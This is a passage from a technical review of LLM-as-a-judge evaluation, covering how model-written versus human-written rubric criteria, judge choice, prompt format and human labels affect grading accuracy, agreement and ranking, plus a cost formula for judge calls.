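| What the judge used | Strictest judge (%) | Most lenient judge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Six hand-written criteria | 95.8 | 100 |
| Twelve criteria from Opus | 0 | 4.2 |
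| Generic scale, pass only at 5 | 12.5 | 79.2 |
| Its own idea of a correct report | 100 | 100 |

Correct reports failed Opus's criteria because the criteria included things the task didn't require, such as advice to close the public folder. The way the criteria were presented made little difference with either list. With Opus's criteria, for example, Sonnet passed only 4% to 8% of correct reports in any of the three forms. The number of criteria mattered only because of what each one required. Using six hand-written criteria instead of two raised the share of flawed reports caught from 52% to 100% without failing any more correct ones. But only 21% of correct reports passed even Opus's four most important criteria.

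The judges disagreed widely about correct reports only on the generic scale. Haiku passed 12.5% of them, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%, because the judges differed in how readily they gave a 5. This supports Prosa's claim that explicit criteria can remove differences between judges. But the judges agreed as closely on Opus's criteria as on the hand-written ones, even though Opus's criteria failed nearly every correct report, so their agreement didn't show which list was better.

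The gap between the two lists doesn't measure how much better people are than models at writing criteria. The researchers planted the flaws and then wrote six criteria to match them. Opus saw only the inventories, had to produce exactly twelve criteria, and wasn't told that advice was optional.

All three judges are also Claude models from the same generation, so the study provides little evidence about judges from different developers. In the ASSERT audit, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 applied the same ten criteria and each ranked itself above the other.

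### How much one failed criterion counts

Small mistakes add up under the all-or-nothing rule, which ASSERT also used. If ten criteria each wrongly and independently fail 5% of correct answers, only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of correct answers pass. Readers of the list wouldn't spot the problem, because each criterion looks 95% reliable. Allowing one failure raises the pass rate to 0.95¹⁰ + 10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹, or about 91%.

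The Microsoft team tried this on a larger set of 108 reports with a shorter list of criteria from Opus. After three rounds of rewording the criteria, the share of correct reports that passed was still 5.6%. Allowing a report to fail one criterion raised that share to 69.4%, with no change to the verdicts on individual criteria.

A looser rule also lets flawed reports through. The study lists every verdict for the account with the payroll files. The hand-written criteria caught five of that account's six flawed reports, but four of those five failed only one criterion and would have passed if the rule had allowed one failure.

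Smaller changes to the rule seem to matter much less. *From Structure to Validity* kept the criteria and verdicts fixed and compared several ways of weighting and grouping them. None consistently improved the results, not even the weighting method that had helped in Shen and colleagues' own tests.

### The same test with human labels

The researchers repeated the experiment on two human-labelled datasets. SummEdits contains summaries of conversations, each labelled as consistent or inconsistent with the conversation. RAGTruth contains answers and news summaries that models wrote from supplied texts, with any unsupported statements marked. Opus wrote ten general criteria for each dataset, in order of importance, and Sonnet was the judge.

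| What the judge used | SummEdits, good passed (%) | SummEdits, bad caught (%) | RAGTruth, good passed (%) | RAGTruth, bad caught (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own overall verdict | 91.1 | 76.0 | 80.6 | 88.1 |
| First 3 criteria | 86.3 | 77.4 | 77.5 | 92.5 |
| First 6 criteria | 79.5 | 80.8 | 55.6 | 96.2 |
| All 10 criteria | 76.7 | 83.6 | 41.2 | 95.0 |

On SummEdits, extra criteria caught more bad summaries but also failed a moderate number of additional good ones. On RAGTruth, going from three criteria to ten failed another 36% of the good answers and caught hardly any more bad ones. One RAGTruth question was why the company Oracle has two chief executives. A good answer was that its founder had stepped down and two people had replaced him. Human annotators accepted this answer, but the judge failed it under criteria that forbid conclusions that go beyond the source.

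Presentation did matter on RAGTruth. The judge passed 75.0% of good answers when the ten criteria were written as one paragraph and 41.2% when the same criteria were a list. With the paragraph, it apparently passed otherwise faithful answers that contained one debatable inference, which the rule for the list required it to fail. The security reports showed no such effect, probably because they clearly met or missed each criterion. Everyday chat has many debatable cases, so it may be closer to RAGTruth.

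### When a model revises the rubric

Developers often ask a model to review a rubric for gaps and ambiguity. The Microsoft team had Opus, Sonnet and Haiku do this for four rounds, starting from the hand-written criteria. The share of correct reports that passed fell from 97.2% to 5.6% and 11.1% in two runs with Opus, 5.6% with Haiku and 63.9% with Sonnet. Most of the new criteria required security advice, as Opus's own list had.

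Judges can agree even when a rubric is faulty. With the version from Opus's first run, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus each passed exactly 5.6% of correct reports. A developer who tested that rubric only by swapping judges would have seen the same pass rate each time and could have missed the fault.

Human labels improved a rubric that review had not improved. After Opus saw 36 labelled reports, it removed the requirement for advice from its own list and added an open question about whether the report mentioned every other weakness in the inventory. About 83% of correct reports then passed. The open question also caught all 12 reports that omitted a weakness Opus had never seen, which was added to the inventory later.

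Further review without labels undid this. Opus deleted the open question as vague, Sonnet narrowed it to a fixed list of items, and Haiku wrote the expected answer into it in several accounts. The share of those 12 omissions that the rubrics caught fell to between 8% and 67%. Across all revisions of the security rubrics, the models deleted 186 criteria. Of these, 78 had caught a flawed report that no other criterion caught, and only two had ever failed a correct one.

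Having the model test its own rubric didn't expose the problem either. Opus wrote sample reports and the verdict it expected for each. The judge's verdicts matched at least 71 of 72, but the rubric still failed 94% of the researchers' correct reports. The samples included the same unneeded advice that the criteria asked for. Limiting the model to deleting or merging criteria was safe on the security reports, but on SummEdits it made the rubric fail another 8% of good summaries.

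### Judges from several developers

Two other experiments varied the grading standard and used judges from more than one developer. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* used GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three reasoning settings, to grade answers to 24 open questions from Taiwanese national exams. With a full rubric, the choice of judge explained 0.2% of the variation in scores. Differences between the answers explained 95.6%, but that figure includes differences in question difficulty, which don't help rank candidates.

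The judges then regraded answers to 12 of the questions with less guidance. Removing the criteria but keeping the official answer left reliability unchanged, at 0.89 on a measure where 1 means the judges are interchangeable. Removing the official answer as well cut it to 0.63 and raised scores by 7 points out of 100. Reliable grading therefore required a shared standard, but not necessarily a list of criteria. Criteria may matter more for advice or creative writing requests, which rarely have an official answer.

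*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used 1,147 pairs of answers with known human preferences. Seven judges picked the better answer with no criteria, with criteria they wrote themselves, and with criteria that people had written from the prompt alone.

| Judge | No criteria (% correct) | Its own criteria (% correct) | Human criteria (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
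| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |

Human criteria raised accuracy by 22 to 28 points over the judges' own criteria. With human criteria, six of the seven judges scored within 3 points of one another, compared with 19 points without criteria. Judges with similar accuracy may still make different choices, but this is better evidence than results from three Claude models that good criteria narrow the differences between judges.

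The gain would probably be smaller on ordinary questions, because Zhang and colleagues chose pairs of answers that tend to mislead judges. In some pairs, for example, the worse answer is longer or better formatted. This selection explains why some judges did worse than chance without criteria.

In one example, a user asks what 120,000 will yield in savings after 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human-written criteria favour an answer that asks for the rate, while the model-written criteria favour one that assumes a rate and does the sum correctly. Any competent judge will follow whichever list it gets, so the choice of list determines whether a chatbot that asks questions beats one that guesses.

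### Whether judges respond to the criteria

All of this assumes that judges apply the criteria they receive. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested this in September by reversing the meaning of HealthBench criteria while keeping the answers fixed. The verdict changed as expected for only 16.8% of answers by Gemma 7B and 32.2% of answers by Llama 3.1 8B.

Those figures come from a test with only one judge, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. Another small model, Mistral 7B, wrote the reversed criteria. The researchers checked these criteria by hand but didn't report how many they examined or how many were faulty.

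The pattern of verdicts also suggests a less serious explanation, because two "not met" verdicts can both be right. Suppose a criterion requires an answer to recommend seeing a doctor, and the reversed version requires it to advise against seeing one. An answer that never mentions doctors fails both. Only two "met" verdicts clearly contradict each other. For Gemma's answers, the judge decided "not met" both times in 82.4% of cases and "met" both times in only 0.8%. For Llama's answers, it decided "met" both times in 3.1% of cases.

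A second test by Bagaria and colleagues avoids this problem. For each criterion, Mistral wrote one answer meant to satisfy it and one meant to violate it. Qwen judged both answers correctly in 37.7% of 493 pairs and got both wrong in 17.8%. However, Mistral may have caused some of those errors by not writing the answers as instructed. The result gives good reason to distrust very small judges, but it doesn't apply to the judges on current leaderboards.

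They also trained a classifier to predict Qwen's verdicts from the wording of the criterion alone, and it did much better than chance. The judge may still have considered the answers, since the wording can show which criteria are hard to meet, just as a teacher could predict from an exam paper which questions most students will get wrong.

*RubricRobustness* (Sharma, Kenstler and Liu, ICLR 2026) kept the rubric fixed and damaged the answers. Reversing the meaning of sentences sharply lowered scores on HealthBench and WildBench. Irrelevant filler had much less effect, and often had to affect more than 35% of sentences before the score dropped by a quarter. If no criterion asks for a concise answer, filler does not lower a candidate's score, whichever judge applies the rubric.

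### Rankings under a different author

*PanCanBench* (Zhao, Damle and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models rank differently when someone else writes the rubric. In the study, 22 models answered 282 real questions from pancreatic cancer patients and their families. Oncology fellows wrote one set of criteria, which models helped to polish and merge, and GPT-5 wrote another from the same guidelines. GPT-5 judged the answers against both sets.

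Scores averaged 17.9 points higher with GPT-5's criteria than with the fellows', but 18 of the 22 models moved by no more than one place. Rankings were far more stable than scores, as they were when benchmarks changed their judge. The top model changed from o3, which scored 82.3 with the fellows' criteria, ahead of Grok-4 with 80.4 and GPT-5 with 78.4, to Grok-4, which scored 95.2 with GPT-5's criteria.

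GPT-5 wrote the criteria, judged the answers and was one of the models ranked, but it didn't come first under its own criteria. Its score stayed below Grok-4's, so it rose by at most 16.8 points, less than the average gain. This is mild evidence that writing the criteria doesn't give a model a large advantage. However, strong models had less room to improve, and any bias GPT-5 had as a judge towards its own answers would have raised its score under both sets of criteria. GPT-5 also wrote its criteria after seeing sample answers from four other models, including Grok-4, but none of its own.

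People who write rubrics have preferences too. Zhao and colleagues attribute the Claude models' low scores mainly to their short answers, which met fewer of the fellows' criteria. A patient who wanted a brief reply might have ranked those models higher.

Evidence is mixed on how much models differ as rubric writers. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) kept Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge of pairs of images and changed only the model that wrote the criteria. The judge matched human preferences 79.2% of the time with its own criteria, 78.3% with GPT-5's and 77.5% with those of a small Qwen model. However, a survey by Chen and colleagues cites work by Siro and colleagues in which rubrics from one model were consistent with each other but differed considerably from those of other models. Models also don't yet match expert rubric writers. The best method in *Rubricon* (2026) had an average correlation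 of only 0.43 with human rubrics on four benchmarks, compared with 0.39 for the method by Shen and colleagues.

### When a candidate writes the criteria

The risk is greatest when the model writing the criteria has seen its own answer, as GPT-5.2 had when it wrote Prosa's. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), models wrote criteria for a section of a research paper, either from the context alone or after also seeing the human author's version. The human version beat Muse Spark 1.1's version by a wider margin when the model writing the criteria had seen the human one. This happened with both Muse Spark 1.1 and GPT-5.6 as the judge, so changing the judge would not have removed the advantage.

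In the additive model, this is one more term, h(w,c), the extra credit that criteria written by author w give to candidate c. When all judges use one author's criteria, h(w,c) is the same for every judge, so it can't be separated from the candidate's quality, b(c), in the data.

A small share of the criteria could produce this kind of advantage. Suppose some criteria describe habits of the model that wrote them, and that model meets them 80% of the time while an equally good rival meets them 40% of the time. Under Prosa's rule, the model that wrote them would gain 0.4 points for every 1% of criteria like this. About one criterion in ten would then give it a lead of 3.8 points, the size of GPT-5.2's lead in Prosa. These rates are invented, and there is no evidence that Prosa's criteria describe their author's habits.

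If Gemini 3 Pro also wrote criteria for Prosa's conversations, researchers could use the same judge to measure GPT-5.2's lead over Gemini under each model's criteria. Half the difference between the two leads would estimate the average advantage a model gains over its rival by writing the criteria.

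## Whether judges who agree also match human graders

If two judges give different yes/no verdicts on the same criterion, exactly one is right. If they give the same verdict, both may be right or both may be wrong. The level of agreement between judges therefore sets a maximum for their average accuracy but no useful minimum. If two judges agree on a share A of verdicts, their average accuracy lies between (1 − A)/2 and (1 + A)/2, which is between 10% and 90% when they agree on 80% of verdicts.

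Prosa's three judges were unanimous on 83.8% of verdicts. When they disagreed, at most two could be right, so their average accuracy is at most 0.838 + 2/3 × 0.162, or about 95%. Prosa's data don't show how far below that their actual accuracy was.

Two judges' numerical scores can also be highly correlated with each other but much less correlated with true quality. Suppose the correlation between the judges is 0.8. If their scores have only true quality in common, each judge has a correlation of √0.8, or 0.89, with true quality. But if a mistake both judges make accounts for half the variance in each judge's scores, true quality accounts for only 30%, and each judge's correlation with it is √0.3, or 0.55, even though the correlation between the judges is still 0.8.

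Researchers usually tell these cases apart by comparing judges with people. People can apply the judge's criteria, which tests the judge's verdicts, or say which answer they prefer, which tests the judge and the criteria together. A judge can do well on the first test and badly on the second if the criteria are poor.

### How well people agree with one another

Human graders also disagree, so a judge's agreement with them means little unless we know how well they agree with each other. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of agreement in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, where five judge models and three people graded 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. The table gives the average correlations between pairs of graders.

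| Quality graded | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural use of language | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Invented facts | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Meeting the task's requirements | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

On the first two qualities, judges agreed with each other about as well as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58% and 66% as high as agreement between people. On the third quality, which graders could check against the request, the figure was 88%. Models' weaker command of languages such as Odia may explain some of the gap on language, so that gap could be smaller in English.

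These figures compare a judge with one person at a time. Many papers instead compare the judge with the average of several people, which is an easier target because averaging removes some of the people's individual errors. If k people have an average correlation h with one another, and the judge has an average correlation r with each of them, then

correlation with their average = r / √[(1 + (k − 1) × h) / k].

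For the task's requirements, this gives 0.418 / √[(1 + 2 × 0.474) / 3] = 0.519. Although that is higher than the 0.474 between two people, it doesn't show that the judges beat human graders. The fair comparison is 0.418 against 0.474, which puts the judges slightly behind.

Poor agreement among people can also make a judge look worse than it is. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three judges and three people scored how comprehensively models had analysed human rights cases. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.41 among the judges and 0.09 among the people, and each judge's correlation with the people's average was only 0.16 to 0.33. The paper concludes that the judges were consistent but not valid. But if the correlation between two people was also roughly 0.09, even a judge that measured true quality perfectly would correlate at only about 0.48 with the people's average.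 The correlation between people may have been higher than 0.09, because they may have differed partly in strictness, which lowers alpha without affecting order. All three people ranked the study's three experimental settings in the same order.

Which human graders a judge is compared with also matters. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), two judges agreed with experts on the coherence, consistency and relevance of summaries much better than crowd workers did. The crowd workers' most common score was 4 for every quality, so agreement with them would have been a poor measure of a judge.

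An overall average can also hide how much people disagree about particular items. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) sorted the items in three benchmarks by how much the human graders agreed. Consensus was low on 3% of items in one benchmark and 50% in another. A judge's average agreement with people therefore depends partly on how many items have a clear answer.

### Rewriting the criteria that judges dispute

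Vague wording is one reason judges disagree, and developers can try to clarify it without human labels. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether clearer wording also makes judges agree more with human graders. They used three sets of answers that people had already graded: news summaries (SummEval), replies to health questions (HealthBench) and lines of dialogue (USR).

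The judges were three Claude models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Claude Opus 5.5 split the grading guidelines for SummEval and USR into sub-criteria, while HealthBench's 34 criteria were unchanged. Han and Kim used a fifth of the data to look for the sub-criteria that judges disagreed on most, and Opus rewrote 23 of them. As a control, Opus also rewrote 23 others that Han and Kim had not selected. Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses and tests in advance and never showed Opus the human labels.

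| Dataset | Alpha between judges, original rubric | Change in alpha after rewriting | Change in agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 0.577 | +0.069 | −0.007 |
| HealthBench | 0.375 | −0.012 | −0.023 |
| USR | 0.659 | +0.027 | +0.005 |

The measure of agreement with people differs between datasets, so the sizes in the last column are not comparable. Only the rise in alpha on SummEval was statistically significant. That rise came from choosing disputed criteria, since rewriting the control criteria left alpha almost unchanged at 0.572. Agreement with SummEval's experts, measured by Kendall's τ, may have risen or fallen slightly (the 95% confidence interval for the change is −0.037 to 0.021).

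For example, suppose a criterion says "The summary covers the important points." Half the judges take this to mean the points the article stresses, and half take it to mean the points a busy reader needs. The experts meant the first. A model that rewrites the criterion without access to the experts' labels has to guess which reading they meant. If it guesses wrong as often as right, the judges will agree with each other more, but on average they'll match the experts no better than before.

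Rewriting disputed criteria may even be worse than rewriting others. Agreement with human graders was slightly lower than in the control on all three datasets, though each difference could be due to chance. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find ambiguous criteria, then using a few human labels or the original instructions to decide what those criteria should mean.

The HealthBench result is weaker evidence, because the five rewritten criteria applied to only 15% of the graded items. In a trial run with invented examples, however, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna agreed on a wrong verdict. One criterion passes a reply only if it asks the user no follow-up questions, but both judges passed a reply that contained nothing else. Haiku's explanation was correct that the reply failed, but its verdict was a pass.

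Han and Kim also tested presenting the original rubric as a list of sub-criteria, without rewriting any of them. Alpha fell slightly on SummEval, from 0.577 to 0.556, and on HealthBench, from 0.375 to 0.358, although the fall on HealthBench could be chance. It barely changed on USR. Listing the sub-criteria therefore didn't make judges agree more. But the judges still gave one score for each quality, so this doesn't test Prosa's method of calculating a score from separate yes/no verdicts.

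### Shared errors on graded criteria

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared judges with human labels on nine sets of answers. Seven mostly used ordered levels, such as 1 to 5. The table shows agreement on these seven, measured by a weighted kappa that counts an error of two levels four times as heavily as an error of one. The judges are the three language models and Jev, the model that returns only probabilities. The last column compares one human rater with the average of the others.

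| Answers graded | Judges with each other | Judges with human labels | One rater with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language learners' essays (ELLIPSE) | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Single dialogue turns (FED) | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Whole dialogues (FED) | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Assistants' replies (HelpSteer2) | 0.66 | 0.31 | – |
| Long answers (LFQA) | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Dialogue on set topics (USR) | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
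| Dialogue between personas (USR) | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

On every set, the judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels. Noisy labels would produce much of this pattern even if the judges were excellent. On four of the six sets with a figure for human raters, the judges matched the labels slightly better than one rater matched the others, though the judges had a slightly easier target because the labels average one more person's ratings.

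The essays are the clear exception. Human raters gave them one of the top two grades 36% of the time, while no judge in this group did so more than about 4% of the time. When judges are all too strict in this way, they agree less with people, but the ranking doesn't necessarily change. The judges had also read different instructions from the human raters, so they may have missed conventions that the raters knew.

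Some of the labels also may not measure the quality they are supposed to. On HelpSteer2, giving every answer the same level would have matched the labels 60% of the time, more often than Jev or any of the three language models did. On LFQA, a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user wrote the answer matched 68% of the labels, and no judge did significantly better.

The language models repeated 96% of Jev's most confident errors. They also repeated 86.5% of the most confident errors made by Perplexity's Decider, compared with 47.9% expected if errors were independent. Replacing the language models with more expensive ones from the same developers hardly changed the result for Jev (94.8%, compared with 52.0% expected). Better judges from the same few developers may therefore continue to share the same errors.

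### RAND's case for a single rubric

In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) at RAND, an American policy research organisation, tested whether splitting up a grade brings judges closer to experts. They compared five grading methods, using five models from OpenAI and Anthropic as judges. They concluded that a single rubric in one prompt was usually best, and that splitting up the grade, which they call criteria decomposition, did consistently worse.

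Their criteria decomposition is very different from Prosa's method. OpenAI's o4-mini turned a general rubric into a tree of broad criteria and sub-criteria, and the same tree was used for every answer. An optimisation program then chose a weight for each sub-criterion to minimise errors on 85 examples, which GPT-4.1 had written to deserve particular scores and o4-mini had checked.

RAND also tested a second way of splitting the grade, called list-of-items, which is much closer to binary rubric scoring. The judge gives a yes/no verdict on each item in a separate prompt, and the score is the number of items that pass. In the table, error is the average distance from the experts' score, as a percentage of the scale, calculated from the published results for all five judges.

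| Test | How RAND split the grade | Average error, single rubric | Average error, split | Best to worst judge, single rubric | Best to worst judge, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | Weighted tree | 12.9 | 15.6 | 11.9 to 13.6 | 13.6 to 18.0 |
| Compliance with harmful requests | Weighted tree | 11.9 | 25.7 | 9.8 to 14.6 | 19.6 to 38.7 |
| Biology answers | Yes/no items | 16.8 | 14.6 | 12.0 to 26.3 | 13.6 to 15.5 |
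| AI agents ordering DNA | Yes/no items | 5.8 | 9.2 | 3.8 to 10.5 | 7.6 to 13.1 |

The weighted tree did worse on both tests where RAND used it. Dev and colleagues suspect that the weights fitted the artificial examples too closely. GPT-4.1 mini's error was 9.0% on those examples and 14.2% on the real essays, which is consistent with this. But the artificial examples may also be easier to grade because they were written to deserve a certain score. The single rubric had another advantage on the real essays, because the experts had used it too.

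A weighted sum may also work badly for some tasks. A judge grading answers to harmful requests has to decide how far each answer complied. If sub-criteria reward clear writing and detail, a polite, detailed refusal could earn points it shouldn't.

The biology test is the best guide to Prosa. Each question has its own list of 1 to 22 items, and the single rubric included the same items, so the two methods differed only in how the judge applied them. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were slightly more accurate with the single rubric, while the other three judges were more accurate with separate verdicts. Separate verdicts helped Claude 3.5 Haiku most, reducing its error from 26.3% to 15.5%.

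With separate verdicts, all five judges had nearly the same error on the biology test. This gives some support to Prosa's claim that yes/no criteria make the choice of judge matter less. But the test had only 48 answers, all from one model, so it can't show whether the judges would rank several models in the same order.

RAND's results are therefore good evidence against general sub-criteria with weights fitted to artificial data. They are much weaker evidence against question-specific yes/no criteria, which did about as well as a single rubric on biology and worse on the DNA task.

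### General questions and checklists

General criteria also failed to improve accuracy in an experiment at Apple. In *SESSE*, Lee, Delgeanu and Youssef (2026) had each judge pick the better of two answers, then write questions based on its own mistakes. For each relevant question, the judge voted for one of the answers or "not applicable", and the majority won. The table excludes pairs where the votes tied.

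| Judge | Right with one overall choice (%) | Right with separate questions (%) | Pairs that tied (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.5 | 93.3 | 3.5 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 88.0 | 82.0 | 2.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 69.8 | 66.3 | 21.3 |

The loss was small enough to be chance for Gemini 2.5 Flash but significant for the other two. Qwen did no better with questions written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, and its best accuracy was again 66.3%. The effect also varied by subject. Gemini 2.5 Flash became much better at recognising when a model should refuse a request, going from 75.9% to 91.5% on one set, but much worse on harmless requests that seemed dangerous.

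Separate verdicts helped weaker judges in RAND's biology test but hurt them in SESSE. A likely reason is that RAND's items stated what a good answer to each question should contain, while SESSE reused general questions that the judge first had to match to the case.

In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) tested checklists that GPT-4o wrote for each question. They used all 48 combinations of eight judges and six ways of writing the checklists. They also tried using a checklist only when a judge had given inconsistent verdicts without one.

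In pairwise comparisons, this selective use significantly improved accuracy in 20 of the 48 combinations. Using no checklist was the worst option for six of the eight judges. When judges instead scored answers from 1 to 5, selective use didn't significantly improve agreement with experts in any combination.

Furuhashi and colleagues took checklists that had lowered agreement with people and removed items one at a time. About 40% of the removals brought the judge closer to the human scores. Yet most of the items whose removal helped looked reasonable, and many resembled items that people had written for the same questions. Furuhashi and colleagues suggest that the human scores may be inconsistent, and the experts' scores correlated at only 0.35 on easy instructions and 0.52 on hard ones. The small judge used for this analysis, Qwen2.5-7B, may also have answered good checklist items incorrectly.

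### Where criteria brought judges closer to people

Other studies found that judges agreed more with people when given criteria. Shen and colleagues' refined criteria raised GPT-4o's agreement with human votes by 6.6 points. In *ResearchQA* (2025), criteria written for each research question helped GPT-4.1 mini predict which answer experts would prefer. Experts agreed with each other 84% of the time, and the judge fell 12.7 points short of that level without the criteria and 9.6 points short with them. In *iRULER* (2026), a judge's essay scores agreed more closely with those of two writing teachers when it used a rubric (weighted kappa of 0.88) than when it didn't (0.76).

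*ResearchRubrics* (2025) reports a larger gain, with judges matching people about 20 points better on yes/no verdicts than on a three-level scale that allowed partial credit. This gain is harder to interpret because part of it is automatic. A random guess matches the human verdict half the time with two options and a third of the time with three. The judges' agreement with people was still at least 12 points below the best agreement between people.

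When people and judges apply the same specific criteria, their agreement can approach that between two people.

| Source | What judges and people graded | Judge with people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PRBench* (2025) | Yes/no criteria for professional questions | Kappa 0.54 to 0.61 | Kappa 0.59 |
| *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) | Checks on proposed scientific laws | Kappa 0.82 | Kappa 0.87 |
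| *LexRubric* (2026) | Criteria for legal tasks | Kappa 0.59 | Not given |
| *InsightPro* (2026) | Scores for research ideas | Correlation 0.59 | Correlation 0.57 |

A judge model can sometimes match human graders without yes/no criteria. In InsightPro, GPT-6 Astra scored 72 research ideas on six broad qualities and agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. Weaker judges agreed with the experts less, with a correlation as low as 0.43 for Qwen3.8 27B.

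Agreement among judges can also be a good sign of accuracy when the criteria are easy to check. Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRICEVAL*, had two people label 506 verdicts on whether answers followed instructions. When four judges all agreed, their verdict matched the human label 96.6% of the time, but when they disagreed, the majority verdict matched it only 69.5% of the time.

Pan and colleagues also tested the format that Prosa used. They had GPT-4.1, one of Prosa's judges, apply criteria either one at a time or as a whole list, with or without giving its reasons first. Each figure below is the average of its accuracy on criteria that answers met and its accuracy on criteria they didn't meet.

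| Format | Verdict only (%) | Reasons first (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole list in one prompt | 63.4 | 70.4 |
| One criterion per prompt | 75.5 | 82.2 |

Prosa had its judges read the whole list of criteria and return only verdicts, which was the least accurate format in this test. But the test understates this format's accuracy because it includes only criteria on which four judges had disagreed while reading whole lists, which leaves out the easy ones. Prosa's judges were probably right more than 63% of the time overall, though a separate prompt for each criterion and written reasons might have made them more accurate.

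The format also affected how far apart the judges' scores were. Three judges graded one model's answers on another set of instructions. When they graded a whole list at once without giving reasons, their scores ranged from 55% to 80%. When they graded each item in a separate prompt and gave reasons, the scores ranged from 62% to 74%.

Judges can still share a bias when they apply criteria, and they may be stricter or more lenient than human graders depending on the task. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three judges confirmed 89% to 98% of the failures experts had marked, but only 22% to 49% of the passes. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician about whether answers expressed enough uncertainty. The difference was weaker compared with the most lenient clinician.

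Some tests of whether a model can replace a human grader would miss a bias that models share. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a model replaced one person in a group grading students' answers, and the group's agreement didn't fall on 91 of 103 criteria. Replacing two people tended to raise agreement, because the models agreed with each other more than people did. Graders can therefore agree more while their grades move away from those people would give.

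### Testing a ranking against people

Most of these studies compare single scores or verdicts. A ranking depends on whether a judge's errors favour one candidate, and a small human sample can easily miss that. Suppose people regrade n verdicts for each of two candidates and disagree with the judge on a share u of them. For each candidate, take the judge's pass rate minus the people's. The difference between the two results estimates how far the judge favours one candidate over the other. If verdicts are independent, its standard error is at most

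√(2u / n).

In *LexRubric*, the judge and the experts disagreed on about 20% of verdicts. At that rate, 1,000 human verdicts per candidate would give a standard error of about 2 points, just enough to detect a bias of 4 points, which is roughly GPT-5.2's lead in Prosa. Reaching that precision would take about 116 of Prosa's conversations, and somewhat more in practice because errors on the same answer tend to be correlated.

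Even then, the test would check only whether the judge had applied GPT-5.2's criteria correctly. Before seeing the criteria, the same people could also say which of the two answers they prefer. If they agreed with the judge's verdicts but preferred the answers of the candidate it scored lower, the problem would be the criteria.

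## What judge-based ranking costs and whether it can be repeated

Developers use judge models mainly because they cost far less than human graders. Malaquias Junior and colleagues report that grading a new candidate on Prosa costs about $2.1. This low cost is due more to the judge's price than to the criteria. They also say that benchmark designers can switch to a cheaper or future judge "without re-baselining", which would mean leaving the old candidates' scores as they are. This advice doesn't follow from Prosa's results, because two judges can give every candidate the same rank but different scores.

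### A formula for the cost

Companies that sell access to models charge by the token, with one price for text the model reads (input) and a higher price for text it writes (output). Suppose a benchmark has N conversations and the judge needs q calls for each. Every call includes P tokens of fixed instructions, C tokens of conversation and A tokens of the candidate's answer. Each conversation has K criteria of c tokens each, and the judge writes W tokens in total about it. Then

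cost per candidate = N × {input price × [q × (P + C + A) + K × c] + output price × W}.

A holistic score uses one call and no criteria, so q = 1 and K = 0. Grading a whole rubric at once also takes one call. Grading one criterion at a time takes K calls, and the judge rereads the conversation and the answer each time.

The table applies the formula to a benchmark of Prosa's size, with 8,408 criteria and 981 conversations averaging 990 tokens. The other figures are invented. Instructions take 300 tokens, each answer 600, each criterion 30 and each verdict 10. Input tokens cost $1 per million and output tokens $5. The holistic judge writes a 300-token analysis, and a judge that gives reasons writes 200 tokens about each criterion.

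| Method | Calls | Cost per candidate |
|---|---|---|
| One holistic score with an analysis | 981 | $3.3 |
| Whole rubric in one call, verdicts only | 981 | $2.5 |
| One criterion per call, verdicts only | 8,408 | $16.6 |
| Whole rubric in one call, with reasons | 981 | $10.9 |
| One criterion per call, with reasons | 8,408 | $25.0 |

Separate calls cost 6.6 times as much as a single call if the judge returns only verdicts. If the judge also gives reasons, they cost 2.3 times as much, because the reasons add the same amount of text, and so the same cost, to both methods.

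*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* measured the difference using real bills. Separate calls required 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.82 times as much for GPT-5.6 Luna, 1.79 times for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 1.23 times for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek's figure is less reliable because a routing service sent its two runs to different mixes of providers. These judges reason before they answer, and output made up more than half of every bill.

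It also helped that providers charge less when a prompt begins with text they have recently processed. Without this discount, Luna's ratio would have been 2.36. The discount covered little more than the fixed instructions, because each prompt gave the criterion before the conversation and the answer. Putting the criterion last should extend the discount to both.

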